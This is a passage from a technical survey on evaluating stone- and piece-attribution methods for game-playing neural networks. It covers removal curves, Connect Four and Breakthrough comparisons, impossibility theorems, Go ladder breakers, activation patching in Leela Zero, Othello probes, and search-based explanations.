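Another approach tests each ranking against the network. The tester removes the highest-ranked stone, then the next, and so on, recording the move's probability after each removal. A ranking that puts the important stones first should make the probability fall quickly. If $p_0$ is the probability on the full board and $p_k$ the probability after $k$ removals, the usual summary over $L$ steps is

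$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}(p_0 - p_k)$$

averaged over many positions. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value means a faster fall.

Samek, Binder and colleagues introduced this measure for photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2016). It generalises a test by Bach and colleagues that flipped single black-and-white pixels, which is closer to deleting a stone. Samek and colleagues replaced 9 × 9 pixel squares with random colours, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of each picture. On three sets of 5,040 photographs, LRP had the largest area, followed by deconvolution, an older backward method. Gradient maps did worse, and on one set they scored below a random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to photographs unlike those the classifier had trained on.

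LRP's lead over the gradient maps may not hold in Go. Those maps discarded the sign and ignored the pixel's value. On a board of zeros and ones, a ReLU network's gradient times input keeps the sign and equals basic LRP.

Samek and colleagues argue that their test does not favour LRP, because the test does not use conservation. But a removal curve favours methods that score stones by removing them. The first step removes a single stone, so ranking by removal scores gives the largest possible first drop, which a backward method can at best match. The test partly measures how well each method predicts the result of a removal, which the removal method has already computed.

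The advantage can disappear after the first step. Suppose the output is 0.7, of which 0.6 depends on having at least one of two interchangeable stones and 0.1 comes from a third stone. Removing either stone of the pair alone changes nothing, so each scores 0, while the third stone scores 0.1 and is removed first. The output then goes from 0.7 to 0.6, 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.225. If the stones are ranked by Shapley values, the pair is removed first and the output goes from 0.7 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0, for an area of 0.325.

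Methods that search directly for the smallest set of inputs that keeps the output high have a larger advantage. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) report in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* that such methods greatly outperform others when parts of photographs are obscured. In one example, however, the pixels selected from a bird photograph formed a bird's head that was not in the original, so the outline of the selection itself became evidence for "bird". A search over Go stones could similarly find a subset of the stones for which the network predicts the same move, but for a different reason.

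Removal curves can also test the signs of a method's scores. If the stones it scores as opposing the move do oppose it, removing them first should raise the move's probability. A curve that starts by removing the most supporting stones gives little information about the opposing ones.

### A tournament in Connect Four

Wäldchen and colleagues avoided unfamiliar boards in their comparison by hiding the colours of some pieces while they trained a policy network through self-play. The network played Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into an upright board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four pieces wins. It received one plane for each colour and a third for empty points, so its input still showed which moves were legal when a piece's colour was hidden.

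They trained three versions. On each turn, the first was given all the colours, the second had a random share of up to half of them hidden, and the third had a random share of up to all of them hidden. Hiding colours during training weakened play. With all colours visible and no search of their own, the three versions won 93.6%, 66.0% and 46.9% of games against a tree search with 1,000 simulations. In a game between perfect players, the first two versions each predicted 39 of the 41 moves correctly, and the third predicted 29. The researchers chose the second version for the tournament.

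Each tournament game matched two scoring methods, which selected the information given to the same network. On every turn, a method scored the pieces for the move that the network would favour with full information. The network then received the colours of only the highest-scored half and sampled its move from the resulting probabilities. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win.

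Three methods performed best, at about the same level:

- DeepShap passes differences from reference boards back through the network to approximate Shapley values.
- Guided backpropagation is a gradient that also discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back.
- The Frank-Wolfe method, named after the algorithm it uses, searches for a small set of colours that keeps the probability of the chosen move close to its original value.

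Plain gradients, LRP with the epsilon rule, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) formed a weaker group. SmoothGrad came last, possibly because its noisy copies of the board are not valid positions. LRP and gradients gave similar results, which is consistent with the two being nearly equivalent in ReLU networks.

Two backward methods matched the Frank-Wolfe search, even though the search works on the quantity the tournament depends on. A backward score can apparently select pieces about as well as a search over partly hidden boards, with less computation. But none of the competing methods hid one piece's colour at a time, which would be the equivalent of prediction-relevance, so the tournament doesn't show how backward scores compare with it. Hiding a colour also differs from removing a piece, because the network's input still shows that the point is occupied.

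Wäldchen and colleagues ranked the pieces by the absolute value of their scores, added up over the two colour planes. The tournament therefore tested whether a method finds influential pieces, and a method with every sign reversed would have done equally well. For plain gradients, the total also includes the effect of placing a piece of the other colour on top of the existing one, and gradients might have done better if this effect had been left out.

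### The three pieces that complete a line

In the same study, Wäldchen and colleagues ran a test with a clearer right answer, using 500 final positions from self-play in which the network gave the winning move a probability of at least 90%. They counted how many of each method's three highest-scored pieces belonged to a line of four that the move completed.

DeepShap, plain gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation all did much better than the best version of sampled Shapley values, which found at least two of the pieces in at least 75% of positions. The researchers had expected sampled Shapley values to do well because these have the strongest theoretical justification. The Frank-Wolfe method generally did worse than the sampled values, partly because it often picked pieces that indicated the right move for another reason. It could therefore keep the network playing well in the tournament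 without identifying the winning line.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the weak result for Shapley values. The researchers used about 26,500 samples, which they say keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. The bound they cite applies to quantities with a range of 1, but a change in probability can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the limit should be 0.02, which is still small.

They attribute this to the network's training. A full Shapley value includes boards with nearly all the colours missing, where no particular move is best. Training included a small reward for spreading the probabilities evenly, but it was too weak to make the network do this when it had little information. Even the version trained with up to all colours hidden gave essentially random outputs on many of these boards.

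This explanation fits the finding by Wäldchen and colleagues that Shapley values improved when they used only orders in which at least half of the colours were already visible, although the scores then need not add up to the output. The researchers suggest training a network to estimate the value of each move instead, because a forecast such as a 50% chance of winning still makes sense when information is scarce. They also suggest adding an "I don't know" output that scores better than a wrong answer during training.

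On these boards, the backward methods came closer to the known answer than the method that averaged over many incomplete boards. This is a reason for caution when using removal as the standard for judging backward scores. The concern is greatest for Shapley values and the later parts of removal curves, because deleting one Go stone changes much less than hiding most of the colours.

### Breakthrough and shogi

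In *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022), Pálsson and Björnsson compared seven methods on a value network for the game Breakthrough. Each player starts with two rows of pieces and wins by getting one to the far side. Pieces move one step straight or diagonally forward and capture only diagonally. The researchers trained an AlphaZero-style agent on 630,000 games against itself, using a board with five columns and six rows.

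They collected 10,000 positions, removed the highest-scored piece of the player to move, and had the agent play the rest of the game against itself. A bigger drop in that player's share of wins suggests that the method had picked a more important piece. The table gives the results for positions the network evaluated as even and for those it evaluated as nearly won.

| Piece removed | Games won from even positions | Games won from nearly won positions |
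|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 90% |
| Top piece by occlusion (removing one piece at a time) | 31% | 50% |
| Top piece by LIME | 34% | 51% |
| Top piece by sampled Shapley values | 38% | 51% |
| Top piece by DeepLIFT | 35% | 51% |
| Top piece by GradientShap | 36% | 57% |
| Top piece by integrated gradients | 38% | 56% |
| Top piece by gradient times input | 49% | 66% |

LIME fits a linear formula to the network's outputs on many boards with random pieces missing. DeepLIFT is the backward method that DeepShap builds on. GradientShap is a version of integrated gradients with randomly sampled starting points.

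Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the positions were evenly divided among the study's nine groups. But gradient times input was clearly worse than the others. The tanh function at the end of the value network can't explain this, because it multiplies all the pieces' gradients by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

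The backward methods that came close to occlusion all compare the position with a reference, usually an empty board. This fits the theory, because a removal score is also a difference between two boards, whereas a gradient measures the slope at just one. DeepShap, which did well in Connect Four, also uses references. Guided backpropagation doesn't, so a method can do well in such tests without a reference.

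Occlusion did best when only one piece was removed, as expected from the earlier argument about removal curves. It lost this lead when Pálsson and Björnsson removed pieces cumulatively, starting with the least important, from positions where the player to move had a slight advantage. LIME and sampled Shapley values kept the share of wins high for longest. Occlusion and gradient times input did notably worse than the other methods, occlusion probably because it underrates pieces that can replace each other.

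In another test, the researchers removed nothing. They took positions four moves before the end of a game, counting both players' moves, and checked how highly each method scored the piece that later reached the far side. LIME and sampled Shapley values gave it high scores, but occlusion and gradient times input did not. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, ranks occlusion last on this test. The order of the methods therefore depends heavily on the test, even with the same network and game. A network may also be right to give the winning piece little weight if another piece could have won just as easily.

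Pálsson and Björnsson then trained a second model to predict a piece's score from simple facts about the position. The piece's row was the most useful fact for predicting occlusion scores, sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients. Two methods can therefore agree largely because both give high scores to advanced pieces. In Go, a stone's distance from the predicted move could have the same effect, so a comparison should check whether the methods still agree among stones at similar distances.

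Removing the lowest-scored piece sometimes helped its owner. When the piece was chosen using sampled Shapley values, its owner's win rate from even positions rose from 51% to 58%. Pálsson suggests that the removal might help the player avoid zugzwang, where every available move makes the position worse. The published maps run from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell from them which pieces hurt their owner.

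*Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves* (2024) scores each piece's attacks, rather than the piece as a whole, for their importance to the policy and value outputs of dlshogi, a program that plays shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The highest-scored attack had a large effect on both outputs. This supports the top of the ranking, as Mandai and Kaneko's removal of the highest-scored stone did in Go, but it provides no evidence about the signs of the scores or the order of the other attacks.

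### Tests with randomised weights

Huber and colleagues checked whether scores for Atari agents changed when they replaced the learned weights with random ones. This test could also be useful in Go. Prediction-relevance passes almost automatically, because it uses the network's final outputs, which change with the weights. Backward methods may fail, because some of their rules discard part of the signal.

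The two-stone network shows how. Its logit is $z = 3h_1 - h_2$, and suppose that new output weights change this to $z = h_1 - 5h_2$:

| Method | Stones 1 and 2, original weights | Stones 1 and 2, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | +3 and −4 | +1 and −6 |
| Gradient times input | +6 and −4 | +2 and −6 |
| Guided backpropagation | +6 and −3 | +2 and −1 |

Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal from $h_2$, so its two maps would look the same after the usual rescaling of colours. Removal and gradient times input both show that stone 2 has become far more important relative to stone 1. This small example shows that a good tournament result cannot replace the test, since a method can find influential pieces without being sensitive to why one move ranks above another. It doesn't prove that guided backpropagation would fail on a full-sized Go network.

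The comparison should cover only the occupied points. With an encoding like Burwick and Ewig's, gradient times input gives empty points a score of zero whatever the weights are, so two maps could look very similar just because both show where the stones are. The rank correlation between the stones' scores before and after randomisation avoids this problem.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Any score that depends on the weights in some arbitrary way will change when they do.

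Two backward methods can also give different results for the same trained network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares LRP with gradient maps on agents that play an Atari game with a ball. LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient maps highlighted the area around it. The gradient maps also left out the tunnel, a feature of the game that the study examined separately. The study describes the LRP results as clearer, but that doesn't necessarily mean they reflect more faithfully how the network works. As in the photograph tests, the gradient maps discarded the sign and weren't multiplied by the input, which may account for some of the difference.

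### Theoretical limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular scores can't reliably answer certain questions about a network. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the output minus its average on some baseline. A linear method, in their sense, scores each input separately when the output is a sum of separate effects. Integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores have both properties.

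Suppose someone wants to use a score to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases slightly. The sensitivity of their decision rule is its worst-case chance of detecting a rise, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting a fall. For any rule that relies only on a complete and linear score, Bilodeau and colleagues show that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

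Tossing a coin achieves equality. For any behaviour near the input and any desired score, the proof constructs a function that has both by changing its values farther from the input, towards the baseline. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

In the sign-reversal example, the function $2s - 3\max(0, s-0.5)$ and the straight line $0.5s$ both have an integrated-gradient score of +0.5, but at $s = 1$ the first is falling and the second is rising. The score alone therefore can't show which way the output is moving at that point. It does show the effect of removing the stone, which lowers the output by 0.5 in both cases.

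The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so as stated it doesn't cover a stone that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend it to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Yet a similar limit applies to Shapley values in Go. The stones in the ladder and the blockade all had the same Shapley value but different removal scores, so no rule based on Shapley values alone can predict the result of removing a stone.

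Bilodeau and colleagues also address typical cases. For the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they state that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for the local slope in 25 to 50% of cases. Their conditions are not quite enough to guarantee this range. If $n = 2$ and the baseline is fixed at 0.8, which they allow, the sign is wrong in only about 2% of cases. The range does follow if the baseline also averages zero.

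Their experiments used eight standard datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. Changing a stone by 10% is meaningless in Go, so these failure rates don't apply there. The researchers also recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which does apply to Go. If the question is "what if this stone were missing?", the way to answer it is a removal test.

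*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups. This is consistent with the case for testing pairs of stones in Go, although someone still has to choose the groups.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead questions the requirements. It calls completeness too restrictive and shows that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. It proposes choosing how to explain simple functions, which are 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere, and adding up those explanations to get the scores for all other functions. One would still have to choose how to divide the credit between two stones when a function is 1 only if both are present.

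A different limit arises when researchers train several networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns inputs that tend to occur together, so that equally accurate models can rely on different ones. It proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking program. The stones of a diamond usually occur together, so two equally accurate Go networks could well rank them differently. Burwick and Ewig claim only to provide a ranking for one fixed network, so this result does not undermine their work, though it would undermine a claim that Go networks in general rely on one particular stone of the diamond.

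*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that every such method depends on assumptions and recommends publishing them with the scores. For a Go map, these would include the output scored, what replaces a removed stone, and any reference board or rule for sharing out relevance. Two maps can disagree even if each is correct under its own assumptions.

### The missing comparison on Go

A literature search found no study that measures how well backward scores and single-stone removal scores agree for the same Go policy network. Mandai and Kaneko came closest, but their test didn't cover the whole ranking. Puri and colleagues compared three methods on their Go puzzle, but all three alter the board. Zhou and colleagues computed their stone scores from interactions, without a backward pass.

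Burwick and Ewig's network would suit such a study because each stone is a single entry in its input. For 1,000 mid-game positions with 65 stones each, the removal scores would need 66,000 runs, or about 80 seconds at the speed of Maddison and colleagues' network. The backward scores would need 1,000 passes for each method. Both kinds of score should be computed for the same output, such as the difference between the logits of the network's first and second choices, because otherwise some of the disagreement would come from comparing different quantities.

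The study should also rank the stones by their distance from the first-choice move. If distance alone predicts the removal scores as well as a backward method does, the agreement is little evidence for the method. The study should then examine stones whose removal scores are large but whose backward scores have the opposite sign. Fading one of these stones from 1 to 0 in ten steps would show where the output changes direction, and so whether the backward score describes a real alternative on the board or only the network's response to a fraction of a stone.

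## Positions where the decisive stones are known

Scoring methods are easier to judge in positions where the rules or tactics determine which stones matter, as they do for the winning pieces in Connect Four. In Go, the best-known example is the ladder.

### A chase that turns on one stone

In the diagram, X is black and O is white. The white stone on the left has one liberty, marked with an asterisk.

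```
 start              after three extensions

. . . . . .         . . . . b .
. . . . . .         . . X * . .
. X . . . .         . X O O X .
X O * . . .         X O O X . .
. X X . . .         . X X . . .
```

If White extends to the marked point, the chain has two liberties. Black fills one, and White must extend again. The chase zigzags across the board until the chain reaches the edge, where Black captures it. But if a white stone is already at b, White's second extension from the right-hand position connects to it, giving the chain at least three liberties. This stone is called a ladder breaker. A failed ladder badly damages Black's position because White can often threaten two of the surrounding black stones at once.

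A ladder can run for 50 moves or more, but nearly all of them are forced, so even beginners can learn to work out the result. When only one stone breaks the ladder, it should be among the stones that most strongly oppose Black's chasing move and among those that most strongly support White's extension. It may be on the far side of the board, so a ranking by distance from the move would miss it. Moving this stone well away from the ladder's path gives a control position, in which its score should be close to zero.

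The test works only if the network takes the breaker into account, and many networks handle ladders badly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested two networks trained on human games. The researchers froze each network and trained an extra output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. On 166,500 ladders, this output was right 59.15% of the time for a convolutional network and 80.01% for one that also had transformer layers. Half of the ladders ended in escape, but the researchers counted uncertain answers as wrong, so the 59.15% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

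*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) reports that its imitation network often misplayed ladders. Of the four Go patterns studied, ladders were also the hardest to detect from the network's hidden layers. If a network like this gives the ladder breaker a low relevance score, the score may be accurate, because the stone may have had little effect on the predicted move.

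KataGo's network receives ladder results that a separate program computes before the network runs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) lists four input planes for them. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture, one plane each for the current position and the positions one and two turns earlier, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. A backward score could therefore assign most of the relevance to the ladder planes and almost none to the ladder breaker. A removal test would find the breaker if the planes were recomputed after the stone was removed.

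### How Leela Zero detects a breaker

Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, has no input planes for ladders but can still judge simple ones. Researchers studied how its policy network does this without search. They generated the start of a ladder, with Black chasing and to move, then made one board with a breaker and one without. They varied the positions of the ladder and the breaker, but used only two starting lengths because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ladders.

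Across 50 such pairs, the move that continues the chase had an average log-probability of −0.925 without the breaker and −3.375 with it. These correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%, so the breaker's prediction-relevance is about −0.36.

This result shows that the network responds to ladder breakers, but it isn't an independent check of removal scores, because comparing the two boards is itself a removal test. The pairs would be an independent test of backward scores, which never use the second board. The researchers didn't score the other stones, so the breaker's place in a full ranking is unknown. The black stones that form the ladder probably have large positive scores, since without them there would be no ladder to continue.

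The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network were responsible. They ran the network on the board without a breaker, but with some hidden values copied from its run on the board with a breaker. They then measured how much of the drop in log-probability this reproduced. If the copied values carried all the information about the breaker, the result would be 100%.

The network has 40 residual blocks, each with 256 channels, or hidden planes. Patching just channel 118 in the first five blocks reproduced 79.9% of the drop in the chasing move's log-probability, while the next most influential channel reproduced 15.7%. The patch replaces 1,805 numbers, five for each point of the board. Applying the 79.9% to the average log-probabilities would lower the chasing move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%, which is 94% of the drop measured in probability.

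The network detects the ladder breaker about as early as its design allows. Each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per block. In one example, the breaker could not affect the chasing move before the fourth block, and channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards by about that block.

The rest of the computation is spread more widely. The researchers identified 154 block-and-channel combinations that help form the signal in channel 118, but together these reproduced only 31.5% of the drop. Their main analysis covered ladders running in one direction, and ladders in the other three directions appear to have similar channels of their own.

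A stone ranking would show that the breaker matters, while patching shows how its effect reaches the move. But channel 118 isn't a ladder detector. It hardly changed when the researchers moved one black stone to eliminate the ladder, although the network's predictions changed completely. As with the diamond filter in Burwick and Ewig's position B, a strong response doesn't show that the network uses the pattern for the predicted move. The breaker's removal score for that move should shrink when the ladder disappears, even though the channel still responds to the breaker.

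Patching could also help check a backward method. If LRP gives the breaker a large negative score, much of that score should remain when only the relevance that passes through channel 118 in the early blocks is kept.

### Changing the network's record of an Othello board

In Othello, the rules determine which squares make a move legal. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The enclosed discs then change colour.

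In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict Othello moves from a list of the earlier moves. These networks never receive the board, so there is no disc to delete from the input, and deleting a move from the list would change which discs later moves flip. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal record of a square.

The researchers first trained a probe to read from the network's hidden values whether each square was empty, black or white. To change a square, they adjusted the hidden values until the probe's output matched the new state, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. In 1,000 positions reachable by legal play, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The predictions averaged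 0.12 errors per position with the intervention and 2.68 without it. This is good evidence that the network uses its internal record of the board to predict moves.

A latent saliency map applies the change to one square at a time and scores each square with the same subtraction as prediction-relevance. But Li and colleagues subtract the board's average score before colouring the map, so a blue square doesn't necessarily oppose the move.

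One network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Its maps gave high scores to exactly the squares that made the predicted move legal. A second network was trained on about 112,000 championship games. Its maps usually highlighted the squares that made the move legal, but also many others.

Li and colleagues attribute the more diffuse maps to the complex strategy behind expert moves. That is plausible, but no one knows which of the additional squares should be highlighted. The interventions may also have been less precise in the championship network, where the probe misread at least 9.4% of squares in every layer, compared with 1.7% in the other network's best layer. Li and colleagues show the maps for selected positions and don't count how often the highlighted squares match the rules.

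Even when the right answer is known, the scores depend on how the tester changes each square. Suppose Black's move encloses three white discs in a single line, with a black disc at the far end. Let the output be 1 if the move is legal and 0 if it isn't.

| Disc changed | Score if it changes colour | Score if the square becomes empty |
|---|---|---|
| White disc next to the move | 1 | 1 |
| Second white disc | 0 | 1 |
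| Third white disc | 0 | 1 |
| Black disc at the end | 1 | 1 |

Turning the second white disc black shortens the line but leaves the move legal, while emptying its square breaks the line. The last row assumes that the line can't be extended to another black disc. Li and colleagues found this pattern in their maps, where only the first of several enclosed discs contributed.

They also note that if a move encloses discs in two directions, changing a square in one line leaves the other line intact, so the move stays legal. They leave this problem to future research. Changing one necessary square in each line at the same time would reveal the interaction, just as removing both breakers does in a ladder that has two.

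### What a ranking of stones leaves out

Even a correct ranking for a ladder shows only that a distant stone matters. A player who knows ladders can work out that the chased chain will eventually connect to that stone, but someone who doesn't would not learn this from the ranking. A ranking of stones also can't include the empty points along the ladder's path, which are just as necessary because a stone on one of them could change the result.

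Some of this missing information may be inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used activation patching on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. In certain positions, patching the hidden values on a square where a piece would land later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's output. That square may be empty in the current position, so a ranking of the pieces would not show its importance.

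*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports chess puzzles in which the middle layers of the same program's policy network favor the correct solution but the final output does not. When the researchers weakened the network's learned bias toward safe play, it output the correct solution in most of these puzzles. A ranking for the final choice would explain the output but would not show that an earlier layer had favored another move.

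Search creates a further gap, between the network's prediction and the move played. In each simulation, AlphaGo Zero's search chooses the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, $P(a)$ is its policy probability, $n(a)$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The policy probability matters most while a move has few visits.

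Suppose the policy gives an attack a probability of 0.665 and a defence 0.245, and $c$ is 1. After 100 simulations, the attack has 60 visits with an average result of −0.2, and the defence has 30 with an average of +0.3. The formula gives −0.09 for the attack and +0.38 for the defence, so the next simulation tries the defence. If the averages stay the same, the defence eventually gets the most visits, so the program plays it. A stone that makes the attack fail ten moves later could decide the outcome and still have a prediction-relevance of zero for both moves.

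A tester could score stones for the agent by deleting each one in turn, repeating the search and comparing the move's share of visits. For a position with 65 stones, searching the original board and the 65 altered ones with 1,600 simulations each takes 105,600 network evaluations, or about two minutes at the speed of Maddison and colleagues' network. The scores would apply to the move the agent plays but, like SARFA's scores for a searching chess engine, wouldn't show the continuation.

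Other researchers explain the search directly. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, propose using the extra statistics collected by common search enhancements, which requires no knowledge of the specific game. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a language model the recorded search tree, including visit counts and value estimates. If the tree has too little evidence to answer a user's question, their system extends the relevant part before answering.

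### Explaining a move by its continuations

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, explain a move by comparing what follows it with what follows a weaker alternative. Their method, BinProp, uses motifs, which are short programs that return true or false for a position. One chess motif checks whether the player to move is ahead in material.

A language model proposes the motifs over 100 rounds. BinProp keeps a motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, by more than one percentage point, and doesn't overlap too much with a better motif. To explain a move, BinProp uses an engine to generate continuations from that move and from the alternative, then selects motifs that tend to be true in the first group and false in the second.

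The test uses 24 positions left out of this selection. In eight, the player has made the best move and kept its advantage. Another eight follow the weaker alternative. In the last eight, the player starts with the best move but loses the advantage through a later mistake. These help identify superficial motifs, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may remain true after the mistake. A motif's generalization score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

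Press and Golubev tested eight language models on 100 chess positions and 100 Go positions, comparing BinProp with asking each model directly for motifs. The table shows average scores for four of the models.

| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
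| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

BinProp raised the average score of all eight models in both games. In chess, the mean gain was 15.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.53 to 17.90).

A program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%, more than any score in the table. A real motif can score lower because it often has the same truth value on similar boards, and a motif that is true on all 24 positions scores zero. The scores are not the percentage of moves that BinProp explains, and they are better evidence that BinProp improves on direct questioning than that its explanations are good.

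Fifteen titled chess players also compared the two kinds of explanation. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 answers, but the confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

In Go, the motifs include estimates of territory from nearby stones and comparisons of how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. The motifs describe what a move achieves, which a stone ranking can't do, but they don't show which stones made the network predict it. Press and Golubev say they don't claim to reproduce KataGo's internal reasoning. A motif could separate good continuations from bad ones even if KataGo computes nothing like it.

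The Go continuations end 8 to 12 moves after the starting position, counting both players' moves. A long ladder would still be in progress at that point, so a motif that checks for captured stones would miss the eventual capture. One could connect the two kinds of explanation by removing the ladder breaker, generating the continuations again and seeing which motifs change.

Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. They compared eight-move continuations of move 37 and three alternatives, and found three properties that held only after move 37. AlphaGo's team had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. If a policy network gave it that probability, no stone could have a prediction-relevance above +0.0001. Log-odds scores have no such limit, but they would still explain the network's low probability for the move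 rather than AlphaGo's decision to play it.
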